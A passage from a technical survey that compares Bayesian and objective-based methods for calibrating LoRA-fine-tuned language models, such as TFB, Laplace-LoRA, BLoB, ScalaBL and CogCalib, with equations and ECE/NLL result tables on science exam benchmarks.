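The columns of $U$ are the directions in which the adapter can change a layer's output, and the singular values $d_1, \dots, d_r$ measure how strongly $B$ amplifies each one. Shi and colleagues define $B' = U\,\text{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^T A$. The product $B'A'$ equals $BA$, so the model's predictions stay the same.

The second step adds Gaussian noise to $A'$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/d_i$ for every entry in row $i$. Dividing by $d_i$ cancels the amplification from multiplying by $B'$, so all the directions available to the adapter get equal noise. For example, if a rank-2 adapter has singular values of 4 and 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0025 in the first row and 0.02 in the second, and multiplying by $B'$ makes both 0.01.

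The third step is a binary search for $\sigma$, which is the same for all layers. For each value it tries, the method measures NLL on an "anchor" set, usually taken from the training questions. If the noise changes the NLL by no more than 0.3%, the method tries a larger $\sigma$, and otherwise a smaller one. In the implementation that Samplawski and colleagues tested, the search starts with a range from 0.001 to 0.2. Five halvings would narrow this range to a width of about 0.006. To answer a new question, the model averages its probabilities over ten random draws of the noise.

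### What the equivalence theorem assumes

Shi and colleagues prove that this search can give the same answer as generalised variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. In their setting, variational inference would choose $\sigma$ to minimise

$$\ell(\sigma) + \beta\,\text{KL}\bigl[q_\sigma \,\|\, P\bigr]$$

where $\ell(\sigma)$ is the average loss with noise of size $\sigma$, $q_\sigma$ is the resulting distribution over weights, $P$ is the prior, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ. The first term favours little noise, while the second favours a distribution as wide as the prior.

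The theorem assumes that the loss is a convex function of $\sigma$ over some range starting at zero, and that the prior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights and wider than that range. Under these assumptions, every positive $\beta$ has a loss limit at which the two procedures choose the same $\sigma$.

The assumption about the prior is unusual because a prior normally describes what is plausible before training, but this one is centred on the result of training. The theorem also doesn't determine the right limit, and 0.3% is a setting that worked well in experiments. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the resulting probabilities will be calibrated, especially on an unfamiliar exam.

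### Results on Llama 3.1

Shi and colleagues applied TFB to three kinds of adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, all trained on OBQA: a plain one, one trained with weight decay, and one that keeps only the means from BLoB. BLoB learns a mean and a spread for each weight in $A$ during fine-tuning. Each cell shows the result before and after TFB, with ECE in percent.

| Adapter | OBQA ECE | Chemistry ECE | Chemistry NLL | Physics NLL |
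|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.8 → 7.2 | 32.5 → 14.6 | 1.91 → 1.39 | 2.25 → 1.49 |
| Weight decay | 12.2 → 9.7 | 34.8 → 27.2 | 1.97 → 1.69 | 2.32 → 2.12 |
| BLoB means | 6.4 → 2.7 | 26.7 → 18.5 | 1.53 → 1.36 | 1.54 → 1.46 |

TFB improved every figure, but by very different amounts. In chemistry, ECE fell by 18 points for the plain adapter and by eight for each of the other two. BLoB's means had the lowest ECE before TFB but a higher ECE than the plain adapter afterwards, though the result varied by almost seven points between runs.

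The contrast between the plain and weight-decay adapters is more puzzling. Their chemistry ECE differed by two points before TFB and by almost 13 afterwards. The search may have selected quite different amounts of noise for the two. The plain adapter's large improvement does not reliably predict how TFB will affect another adapter.

The form of the noise seems to matter less than its amount. Shi and colleagues also added two simpler kinds of noise to BLoB's means, one spread over the whole weight matrix and one with the same standard deviation for every entry of $A'$. The chemistry ECE was 17.8% with the first and 18.3% with the second, compared with 18.5% for the standard method. Both also did about as well as the standard method in physics. Scaling the noise by the singular values therefore had no visible benefit on the college exams, although it did somewhat better overall on familiar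 tasks.

### Both methods on Qwen3

Samplawski and colleagues applied both methods to their Qwen3 models. The figures are again ECE in percent.

| Parameters | OBQA, plain | OBQA, Laplace | OBQA, TFB | Chemistry, Laplace | Chemistry, TFB | Physics, Laplace | Physics, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 20.9 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 28.7 | 26.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 20.3 | 18.3 |
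| 4 billion | 7.3 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| 8 billion | 5.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 23.8 |
| 14 billion | 4.6 | 15.2 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 20.4 |

The methods gave similar results for the two smallest models. For the three larger ones, Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE in chemistry and physics, but it made calibration on OBQA worse than with no correction. For the model with 14 billion parameters, Laplace-LoRA's ECE was about the same on OBQA as on the college exams.

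### Is Laplace-LoRA underconfident on familiar questions?

Qwen3-14B is clearly underconfident. As calculated earlier, underconfidence must account for most of its ECE on OBQA. The same reasoning gives a range for its average confidence on OBQA and on each of the two parts of ARC when the training and test questions come from the same source.

| Trained and tested on | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | Possible average confidence |
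|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 4,957 | 94.7% | 15.2% | 79.5% to 90.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 97.2% | 40.8% | 56.4% to 62.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 90.1% | 45.7% | 44.4% to 64.2% |

On OBQA, average confidence was at least 4.6 points below accuracy. On ARC-Easy it was at least 35 points below, so the model was right 97% of the time but on average only about 60% sure. On ARC-Challenge, the method also lowered accuracy from the 93.5% reached with plain fine-tuning. Random variation in the scores can change which option ranks highest on average.

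The way the method measures curvature may explain this. For two options, a training question contributes to the Fisher matrix in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence. A question answered with 99.9% confidence therefore counts about a fiftieth as much as one answered with 95%. If the model's confidence is close to 100% on its training answers, the loss looks nearly flat around the trained weights, and the Gaussian becomes wide. The Gaussian can then include weights with which the model would get many training questions wrong, because curvature at one point doesn't show where the loss starts to rise.

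The results fit this explanation. The problem is worst on the smallest training sets, which the model went through most often (about 18 times for ARC-Challenge, nine for ARC-Easy and four for OBQA). It also grows with model size. On ARC-Easy, ECE with Laplace-LoRA rises from 5.0% in the smallest model to 40.8% in the largest. Samplawski and colleagues didn't test the explanation, but they suspect that poor curvature estimates from small training sets caused Laplace-LoRA's weak results in a separate experiment.

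A large reduction in confidence works better on the college exams. Laplace-LoRA cut Qwen3-14B's NLL in physics from 1.56 to 0.76, and its ECE of about 14% in both subjects is only slightly above what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. The earlier temperature example shows a similar trade-off, since a temperature of about 2.5 suited physics but would have left the model about five points underconfident on OBQA.

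### Noise chosen on familiar questions

TFB has the opposite weakness. Its search stops when noise begins to affect answers to the training questions, and physics may require much more noise than that. This limit makes TFB unlikely to leave the model very unsure of familiar questions, and on OBQA it improved calibration for all five Qwen3 models. On physics questions, however, Qwen3-14B's average confidence with TFB could still have been as high as 86%, with an accuracy of 66%.

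Temperature scaling also relies on OBQA, but it uses held-out questions, where the model's mistakes show some of its overconfidence. TFB normally uses training questions and is designed only to keep the NLL near its current value. If the model has learned these questions well enough to have an NLL of 0.05, the 0.3% rule limits the change to 0.00015.

Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can usually be given a larger tolerance, and that users can run the search on a separate set of questions. These questions can be unlabelled, in which case the model's own answers serve as labels. A larger tolerance would reduce confidence further, but choosing how large to make it requires labelled physics questions.

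## Does it help to learn the uncertainty during fine-tuning?

Learning an adapter's uncertainty along with its weights usually lowers ECE on college chemistry and physics exams by roughly a quarter to a half, compared with plain fine-tuning. On these exams, however, it has not clearly beaten Laplace-LoRA, which adds the uncertainty after fine-tuning. Its advantage is clearer on familiar questions, especially after training on a small dataset.

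Wang and colleagues introduced this approach for LoRA in 2024 with BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation). Later methods mainly change which parts of the adapter are random.

### How BLoB works

In plain fine-tuning, every entry of the adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$ is a single number. BLoB gives each entry of $A$ a mean $M_{ij}$ and a standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$, and trains both. The entries of $B$ are still trained as single numbers. In Llama 2 7B, the $A$ matrix of one attention adapter has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries, so BLoB learns 32,768 standard deviations for it. The standard deviations increase the number of trainable parameters by almost half.

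At each training step, BLoB draws a matrix $E$ of standard normal noise and computes

$$A = M + \Omega \circ E$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. If an entry has a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.010, and its noise value is −1.2, the model uses 0.018 at that step. This way of sampling is known as the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is in $E$, so $A$ varies smoothly with $M$ and $\Omega$, and the usual training algorithm can compute gradients for both.

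The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{F} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid A, B)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl[q(A) \,\|\, P(A)\bigr]$$

The first is the total NLL on the training questions, averaged over the noise. The second is the KL divergence between the learned distribution $q(A)$ and the prior $P(A)$, a Gaussian around zero with a standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of 0.2 for every entry. Each entry contributes

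$$\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\Omega_{ij}} + \frac{\Omega_{ij}^2 + M_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

For an entry with a mean of zero, the KL divergence is 2.5 if the standard deviation is 0.01, 0.9 if it is 0.05, and zero if it is 0.2. The KL term therefore widens every distribution towards the prior, while the NLL term keeps a distribution narrow where noise would make the model's answers to training questions worse.

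The standard deviations start at about 0.002 or less, so they have to grow a lot within 5,000 steps. An older method, Bayes by Backprop, computes each one from a trained parameter $\rho$ as $\log(1 + e^{\rho})$, while BLoB uses the square of the parameter. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the KL term then raises a small standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$ by about $4\eta$ per step, compared with $\eta\,\Omega_{ij}$ under the older formula. At a standard deviation of 0.01, that makes growth 400 times faster. When Wang and colleagues minimised the KL term alone, the squared version converged in about 5,000 steps and the older one in nearly 100,000.

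Wang and colleagues left $B$ without noise to keep training stable. $B$ starts as all zeros, so noise in $A$ has no effect on the model's output until $B$ grows. Noise in $B$ would disturb the output from the first step. When they gave both matrices the same noise settings, training failed on every dataset.

To answer a test question, BLoB draws ten versions of $A$, runs the model with each and averages the ten sets of probabilities.

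### Why learn the weights and the uncertainty together?

Wang and colleagues argue that an uncertainty method applied after training depends too heavily on the weights that training happened to produce. They believe that training the model first and estimating its uncertainty afterward inevitably leads to a worse estimate of the posterior.

A standard approximation helps to show what joint training could add. If $L$ is the total NLL on the training questions and $c_{ij}$ is its curvature with respect to one entry of $A$, then for small amounts of noise

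$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(M + \Omega \circ E)\bigr] \approx L(M) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{ij} c_{ij}\,\Omega_{ij}^2$$

Adding the KL term and minimising over $\Omega_{ij}$ gives

$$\Omega_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{c_{ij} + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

This is the Laplace-LoRA formula for a single weight, with a prior precision of $1/0.2^2 = 25$. As far as the approximation holds, BLoB and Laplace-LoRA would use the same amount of noise if both were centered on the same weights.

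BLoB can still end up with different weights from plain fine-tuning, because its loss includes a curvature term that moves the mean weights towards values where small changes affect the loss less. BLoB also calculates the loss at the noisy weights, so its training takes into account steep rises in the loss further from the means, which Laplace-LoRA's curvature estimate can miss.

This second difference probably explains BLoB's clearest success. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the small training sets on which Laplace-LoRA left Qwen3-14B badly underconfident. On new questions from the same source, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6% on ARC-Easy and 4.0% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 4.2% and 10.1% for plain fine-tuning and 33.8% and 37.9% for Laplace-LoRA.

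### BLoB in chemistry and physics

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OBQA with BLoB, then tested it on the college exams. The figures are averages over three runs, and ECE is in percent.

| Method | Chemistry ECE | Physics ECE | Chemistry NLL | Physics NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.7 | 29.6 | 1.56 | 1.66 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 15.7 | 26.1 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Ensemble of three | 12.0 | 17.5 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
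| Laplace-LoRA | 10.8 | 13.9 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| BLoB, means only | 15.1 | 22.9 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 9.8 | 18.3 | 1.38 | 1.46 |

BLoB had the lowest ECE in chemistry, by one point. Laplace-LoRA and the ensemble had a lower ECE in physics and a lower NLL in both subjects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BLoB's performance drops slightly under the larger shift and describe it as comparable to these two methods there. On OBQA itself, BLoB was clearly ahead, with an ECE of 3.8%, compared with 8.7% for Laplace-LoRA and 12.6% for plain fine-tuning.

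In the row for BLoB's means, which uses no noise at test time, ECE was almost seven points lower than with plain fine-tuning in both subjects, which is more than half of BLoB's total improvement. This supports the argument that joint training finds better weights, although the KL term also pulls the means towards zero, which may account for some of the difference.

Physics is an odd test for Llama 2 because the model's accuracy there is only about 30%. A calibrated model that was right 32% of the time and equally confident on every question would have an NLL of about 1.37, barely below the 1.39 from giving every option equal probability. The best strategy is close to treating every question as a guess, so a method scores well mostly by lowering confidence. Laplace-LoRA's average confidence was at most 45.5% (31.6% accuracy plus 13.9% ECE), while BLoB's could have been as high as 49.9%.

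### ScalaBL: one random number per direction

BLoB's standard deviations add millions of parameters in a large model. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues designed ScalaBL to avoid this. It inserts a short random vector $s$ between the adapter's two matrices:

$$h = W_0 a + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A a$$

The vector has one entry for each of the adapter's $r$ directions, and each entry scales that direction's effect on the output. ScalaBL learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry, using the same kind of loss as BLoB, while $A$ and $B$ stay ordinary trainable matrices. At rank 8, this adds 16 parameters per adapter, or 912 across the 57 adapters used with Qwen2.5-7B in these experiments.

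The noise also scales differently in the two methods. In BLoB, the noise in direction $k$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_j \Omega_{kj}^2 a_j^2}$, which depends on the size of the layer's input $a$. In ScalaBL, it is proportional to $|A_k a|$, where $A_k$ is row $k$ of $A$. ScalaBL therefore adds almost no noise for a question that barely activates any of the adapter's directions, even if the question is unlike anything in the training data. Even so, the results don't show a serious weakness in physics. The table gives averages over eight runs on Qwen2.5-7B, with ECE in percent.

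| Method | Added trainable parameters | OBQA ECE | Chemistry ECE | Physics ECE | Chemistry NLL | Physics NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 6.4 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 1.53 | 1.18 |
| Ensemble of three | 7.5 million | 5.0 | 19.5 | 17.3 | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| BLoB | 1.6 million | 2.2 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| ScalaBL | 912 | 2.4 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 1.26 | 0.96 |

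ScalaBL and BLoB are within a point of each other on every ECE. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE in both college subjects, but it was also less accurate: 48.8% in chemistry, compared with 54.7% for BLoB and 53.0% for plain fine-tuning. (The accuracies of BLoB and ScalaBL fit exams of 96 questions, while those of plain fine-tuning fit exams of 100, so the methods may not have answered exactly the same questions.)

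Samplawski and colleagues also tried noise with a full covariance matrix, which lets the entries of $s$ vary together. Calibration was about the same or worse on most of the six tasks, and on the smallest Winogrande set ECE rose from 8.9% to 13.3%.

The reduction in parameters lowers total memory use only slightly, because the frozen model takes up most of the memory. Training Qwen2.5-7B on Winogrande needed 22.8 gigabytes with ScalaBL and 23.5 with BLoB. Both methods also need to run the model ten times per test question.

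Samplawski and colleagues then applied both methods to Qwen2.5-32B, but only on familiar questions. After training on OBQA, the model had an ECE of 2.2% with plain fine-tuning, 2.3% with ScalaBL and 2.5% with BLoB. The model is so accurate on OBQA that it has almost no overconfidence to correct, so the methods could only help on harder questions.

### Uncertainty only in the last layer

*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) proposed PoLAR-VBLL, in which only the last layer's weights are random. The rest of the model turns a question $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi$. The last layer multiplies these by a weight vector $\theta_c$ for each option $c$ to get that option's score. PoLAR-VBLL gives each $\theta_c$ a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_c$, so the score has a mean of $\mu_c^T\phi$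 and a variance of $\phi^T S_c\,\phi$. The model computes the features only once per question and can then draw as many sets of scores as needed with little extra computation.

This design also makes random draws unnecessary during training. For a question with correct option $y$, the average NLL over the noise is at most

$$\log \sum_c \exp\!\left(\mu_c^T\phi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi^T S_c\,\phi\right) - \mu_y^T\phi$$

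and PoLAR-VBLL minimises this limit plus a KL term. If all four scores have a variance of 2, the limit is 1 higher than it would be without noise. Training therefore reduces the variance for features that are common in the training questions. A physics question gets more uncertain scores only if its features differ from those of school-science questions.

Ordinary LoRA may make uncertainty harder to learn at the last layer. Xiang and colleagues found that LoRA's changes to a weight matrix tend to collapse into almost a single direction, whatever the rank, which could make the last layer's inputs similar for different questions. They therefore use a different adapter, PoLAR, whose directions stay at right angles to one another. After training, they can also replace the learned covariance with one from a Laplace approximation, as in Laplace-LoRA but for the last layer only.

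Several methods were compared on Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA (OBQA), including C-LoRA, which Rahmati and colleagues introduced in 2025. C-LoRA uses small neural networks to set the noise separately for each input. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in percent.

| Method | OBQA ECE | Chemistry ECE | Chemistry NLL | Physics NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.3 | 28.7 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
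| Laplace-LoRA | 7.4 | 11.7 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| C-LoRA | 5.3 | 28.0 | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| BLoB | 5.3 | 13.2 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| PoLAR-VBLL, no Laplace step | 3.0 | 15.1 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| PoLAR-VBLL, with Laplace step | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

In physics, BLoB had an ECE of 11.3%, PoLAR-VBLL without the Laplace step 15.6%, and C-LoRA 35.3%.

Xiang and colleagues credit most of PoLAR-VBLL's good calibration to the uncertainty it learns during training and describe the Laplace step as a refinement. This fits the OBQA results, where the step lowered ECE by less than a point. In chemistry, however, it lowered ECE by almost five points, and without it PoLAR-VBLL did worse than Laplace-LoRA applied to a plainly fine-tuned adapter.

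The better adapter didn't consistently help either. When Xiang and colleagues combined BLoB with PoLAR, ECE fell from 5.3% to 2.4% on OBQA, but rose from 13.2% to 20.3% in chemistry and from 11.3% to 18.4% in physics. Keeping the adapter's directions apart evidently isn't enough to reduce a model's overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

### Noise that depends on the question

C-LoRA improved calibration on OBQA but left it almost unchanged on chemistry. These results suggest a general difficulty with input-dependent noise. The network that sets the noise for each question could in principle add more to harder ones, but it learns only from OBQA, which has no college physics questions.

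*BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the adapter's effective rank from one question to the next. It multiplies each of the adapter's $r$ directions by two random, non-negative numbers. One belongs to the layer and is the same for all questions, while a small network produces the other from the input. The priors for both put most of their probability near zero, so a rank-8 adapter might use three directions for one question and six for another. Using fewer directions limits how closely the adapter can fit a small training set. Duan and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training and test performance, and the bound depends on the number of directions in use rather than the maximum rank.

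They report better calibration than earlier Bayesian adapters on a range of language tasks. As with C-LoRA, it is unclear whether this would extend to physics, because the network that chooses the directions was trained only on familiar inputs.

### Bayesian-LoRA and Gaussian processes

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random but control each of them with a much smaller random matrix. The idea comes from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise an uncertain function by its values at a few points. For each adapter matrix, the method learns a distribution over a 9-by-9 matrix $U$ and two projection matrices, $T_r$ and $T_c$. It then draws

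$$A \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(T_r\,U\,T_c,\ \lambda^2 \Sigma\bigr)$$

and does the same for $B$ with its own small matrix. The product $T_r\,U\,T_c$ stretches the 81 numbers in $U$ to the size of $A$, and $\lambda$ sets how much further noise to add. The distribution of $U$ need not be Gaussian, because Lin and colleagues pass Gaussian samples through a normalising flow, an invertible transformation that the model also learns. At test time, the method averages four draws.

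Lin and colleagues evaluated Llama 2 7B on the older version of the off-distribution test, which uses exams in computer science, engineering, law and health. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Method | OBQA | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
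| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA did best in three of the four unfamiliar subjects and had the lowest NLL in all four. Lin and colleagues suggest that a correction fitted after training becomes unreliable under a severe distribution shift, while uncertainty learned during training remains more reliable. But BLoB also learns its uncertainty during training, and it did worse than temperature scaling in engineering and law.

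Bayesian-LoRA improves on plain fine-tuning by less than Lin and colleagues' comparison suggests. They report an ECE of 34% to 38% for plain fine-tuning in these subjects, which matches Yang and colleagues' results after a fixed number of steps. Bayesian-LoRA instead keeps the checkpoint with the lowest NLL on held-out questions. When Yang and colleagues also used held-out questions to choose the stopping point, plain fine-tuning had an ECE of 21% to 28%. Compared with those results, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is still 10 to 12 points lower in three subjects, but no lower in engineering.

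Bayesian-LoRA also trains with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct option slightly below 100% and so reduces confidence by itself. To check whether the noise mattered, Lin and colleagues shrank it almost to zero. On OBQA, ECE rose from 5.7% to 9.8%, the same as with plain fine-tuning. If that run also used label smoothing, the smoothing did little on OBQA, though it might do more in unfamiliar subjects.

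### Are the gains larger than the variation between runs?

Samplawski and colleagues repeated much of BLoB's original experiment on Llama 2 7B. They used Wang and colleagues' code and settings but stored each frozen weight in 16 bits instead of 8. The table compares the ECEs from both experiments, in percent, with the variation between training runs.

| Method | Chemistry, original | Chemistry, repeat | Physics, original | Physics, repeat |
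|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.7 ± 0.3 | 22.6 ± 2.5 | 29.6 ± 1.3 | 29.4 ± 2.3 |
| Dropout | 17.9 ± 0.6 | 23.8 ± 3.0 | 29.5 ± 4.2 | 32.7 ± 4.0 |
| Ensemble of three | 12.0 ± 4.6 | 15.9 ± 1.5 | 17.5 ± 1.3 | 20.9 ± 2.5 |
| BLoB | 9.8 ± 1.4 | 15.4 ± 3.4 | 18.3 ± 1.4 | 22.7 ± 0.7 |

When the experiment was repeated, BLoB's ECE rose by 5.6 points in chemistry and 4.4 points in physics but fell slightly on OBQA, to 2.8%. In the same repeat, ScalaBL's ECE was 16.0% in chemistry and 22.0% in physics. The exams were essentially the same both times, so the choice of questions can't explain much of the change. A lead of four or five points in a single paper could therefore disappear when someone else runs the experiment.

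BLoB did better than plain fine-tuning in both columns for both subjects, and again on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Over the eight Qwen2.5 runs, BLoB's physics ECE was 6.3 points lower, with a standard error of about 1.4 from the variation between runs.

BLoB isn't consistently better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA. Its ECE was lower only in Wang and colleagues' chemistry test, by one point. In physics, Laplace-LoRA's ECE was five points lower over the eight Qwen2.5 runs, with a standard error of 1.8.

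With its Laplace step, PoLAR-VBLL had an ECE 1.4 points lower than Laplace-LoRA's in chemistry, but each method's ECE varied by about a point between runs. Both ECEs are also close to the 11% that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on 100 questions, so ECE can hardly distinguish the methods. Their NLLs are nearly the same, at 1.16 and 1.19 in chemistry and 1.20 and 1.22 in physics.

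Bayesian-LoRA's improvement on law is the most likely to be real. MMLU's professional law exam alone has about 1,500 questions, so the result depends much less on which questions happened to be chosen than the results in chemistry or physics do. Bayesian-LoRA's ECE on law was nearly nine points lower than BLoB's, which varied by only 2.1 points between runs. It was also six points lower than temperature scaling's, but that varied by almost six points between runs.

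## Can the training objective itself prevent overconfidence?

Changing the training objective can remove a good part of the overconfidence, even in subjects the model didn't train on. UQ4CT, CogCalib and CALM each do this with one set of weights and no posterior. Researchers have done little testing of these methods on college chemistry and physics. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering are harder to correct. Their confidence in the final answer stays close to 100% unless the training targets that confidence directly.

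### UQ4CT: a mixture of adapters

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs*, replace each adapter with eight, called experts. At every layer, a small trainable component called the router uses a softmax to weight the experts based on the model's internal state. The layer uses only the two experts with the highest weights, so the mixture varies with the prompt.

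UQ4CT treats the router's weights as a measure of certainty. It adds up the two highest weights $R_1^\ell$ and $R_2^\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ and averages the sums over all $L$ layers:

$$\text{FLU}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl(R_1^\ell + R_2^\ell\bigr)$$

FLU stands for "functional-level uncertainty", although a high value means the router is certain. If the router gives the top two experts 60% and 30% at every layer, FLU is 0.9. If it weights all eight experts equally, FLU is 0.25, the lowest possible value.

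During training, UQ4CT compares FLU with whether the model answered correctly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{b} + \beta\,\bigl(c(x) - \text{FLU}(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_b$ keeps the router from relying on the same few experts, and $c(x)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 1$ and an FLU of 0.9, the last term is 0.01 after a right answer and 0.81 after a wrong one. If the model gets 70% of similar questions right, this term is lowest on average at an FLU of 0.7.

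Niu and colleagues prove that the penalty is smallest when FLU equals the probability of a correct answer. But the proof is about the router's weights and doesn't link them to the probabilities of the answer options, which ECE depends on. The penalty also relies on training questions, most of which the model may soon answer correctly.

The penalty improves the answer probabilities in practice. In tests of Llama 2 7B on five familiar tasks, Niu and colleagues report that UQ4CT reduced ECE by more than 25%. ECE was actually at least 34% lower than with the best competing method on every task. On OBQA, ECE was 5.0% with UQ4CT, 10.2% with plain fine-tuning, and 12.9% with the same mixture of adapters but no penalty, so the extra adapters can't explain the improvement. But the method is sensitive to its settings. When Niu and colleagues phased the penalty in over the first 50 training steps, ECE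 on OBQA rose to 10.3%.

They also tested the OBQA-trained models on unfamiliar questions. For the larger shifts, they used the original four MMLU subject areas, none of which is chemistry or physics. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.3 | 16.7 | 29.7 | 32.3 | 29.2 | 31.0 |
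| Ensemble | 11.1 | 15.1 | 22.4 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| Mixture, no penalty | 14.5 | 19.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| UQ4CT | 6.5 | 8.9 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 25.9 | 21.9 |

UQ4CT had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on every test, but most of the overconfidence in the four MMLU subject areas remained. The comparison left out temperature scaling, which had a lower ECE than UQ4CT in all four areas (16% to 23%) when Yang and colleagues tested it with the same model and exams. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues used held-out questions to choose when to stop training.

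### CogCalib: a penalty only on what the model knows

Ziming Wang and colleagues designed CogCalib around their finding that questions a model can already answer mainly raise its confidence. It adds a penalty on confidence for those questions and trains on the others as usual:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{cal}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $I$ is 1 if the question's current NLL is at or below a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise.

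At regular intervals during training, CogCalib updates the threshold $t$ by running the model on a sample of the training questions (500 for OBQA) and picking the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. This is easy with four lettered options, because the model always picks the correct option if that option's probability is above 50% and never if it is below 25%. A good threshold therefore lies between 0.69 and 1.39, the NLLs for those two probabilities. That probably explains why the NLL rule agreed with the slower test for known questions 99.4% of the time on OBQA, compared with about 84% on open-ended questions.

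CogCalib can use any of three existing penalties. With label smoothing, the target might be 92.5% for the correct option and 2.5% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct score is 3.6 points above the rest, so a wider gap no longer helps. The margin penalty applies only to gaps above a set size. If the scores are 6, 3, 1 and 1 and the margin is 4, it affects only the two gaps of 5. The entropy penalty favours spreading probability over the options, whatever the scores.

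Across seven tasks, CogCalib reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with plain fine-tuning. The table shows ECE in percent after training on OBQA, with the versions of CogCalib in the last three columns.

| Test set | Plain | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Label smoothing | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.0 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
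| Business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Culture | 17.6 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| History | 19.2 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 9.5 |

These are large improvements, and chance can't explain much of them, because the four MMLU subject areas together have nearly 3,000 questions. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

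The entropy version had the highest ECE of the three on OBQA but the lowest on all the harder tests in the table. It may have been underconfident on OBQA, where its accuracy was 86.2% and its average confidence could have been as low as 79%.

In these experiments, temperature scaling lowered ECE on OBQA by only 1.3 points for Llama 3 8B and by two points, from 20.9% to 18.9%, for Llama 2 13B. These reductions are surprisingly small, because a temperature fitted on held-out OBQA questions should remove much of the calibration error on OBQA itself. The fit may have been poor, in which case CogCalib's advantage over temperature scaling is smaller than it looks.

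CogCalib's only physics results are for models trained on open-ended questions. After training on HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B's ECE on MMLU's physics questions fell from 22.9% to 11.5% with label smoothing and 9.1% with the entropy penalty. After training on MedMCQA, it fell from 18.1% to between 9.8% and 13.4%, depending on the version of CogCalib. This wider physics set has about 640 questions, which makes it much more reliable than the college exam alone. It is unknown whether CogCalib does as well in physics after training on OBQA.

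### CALM: raising entropy on held-out questions

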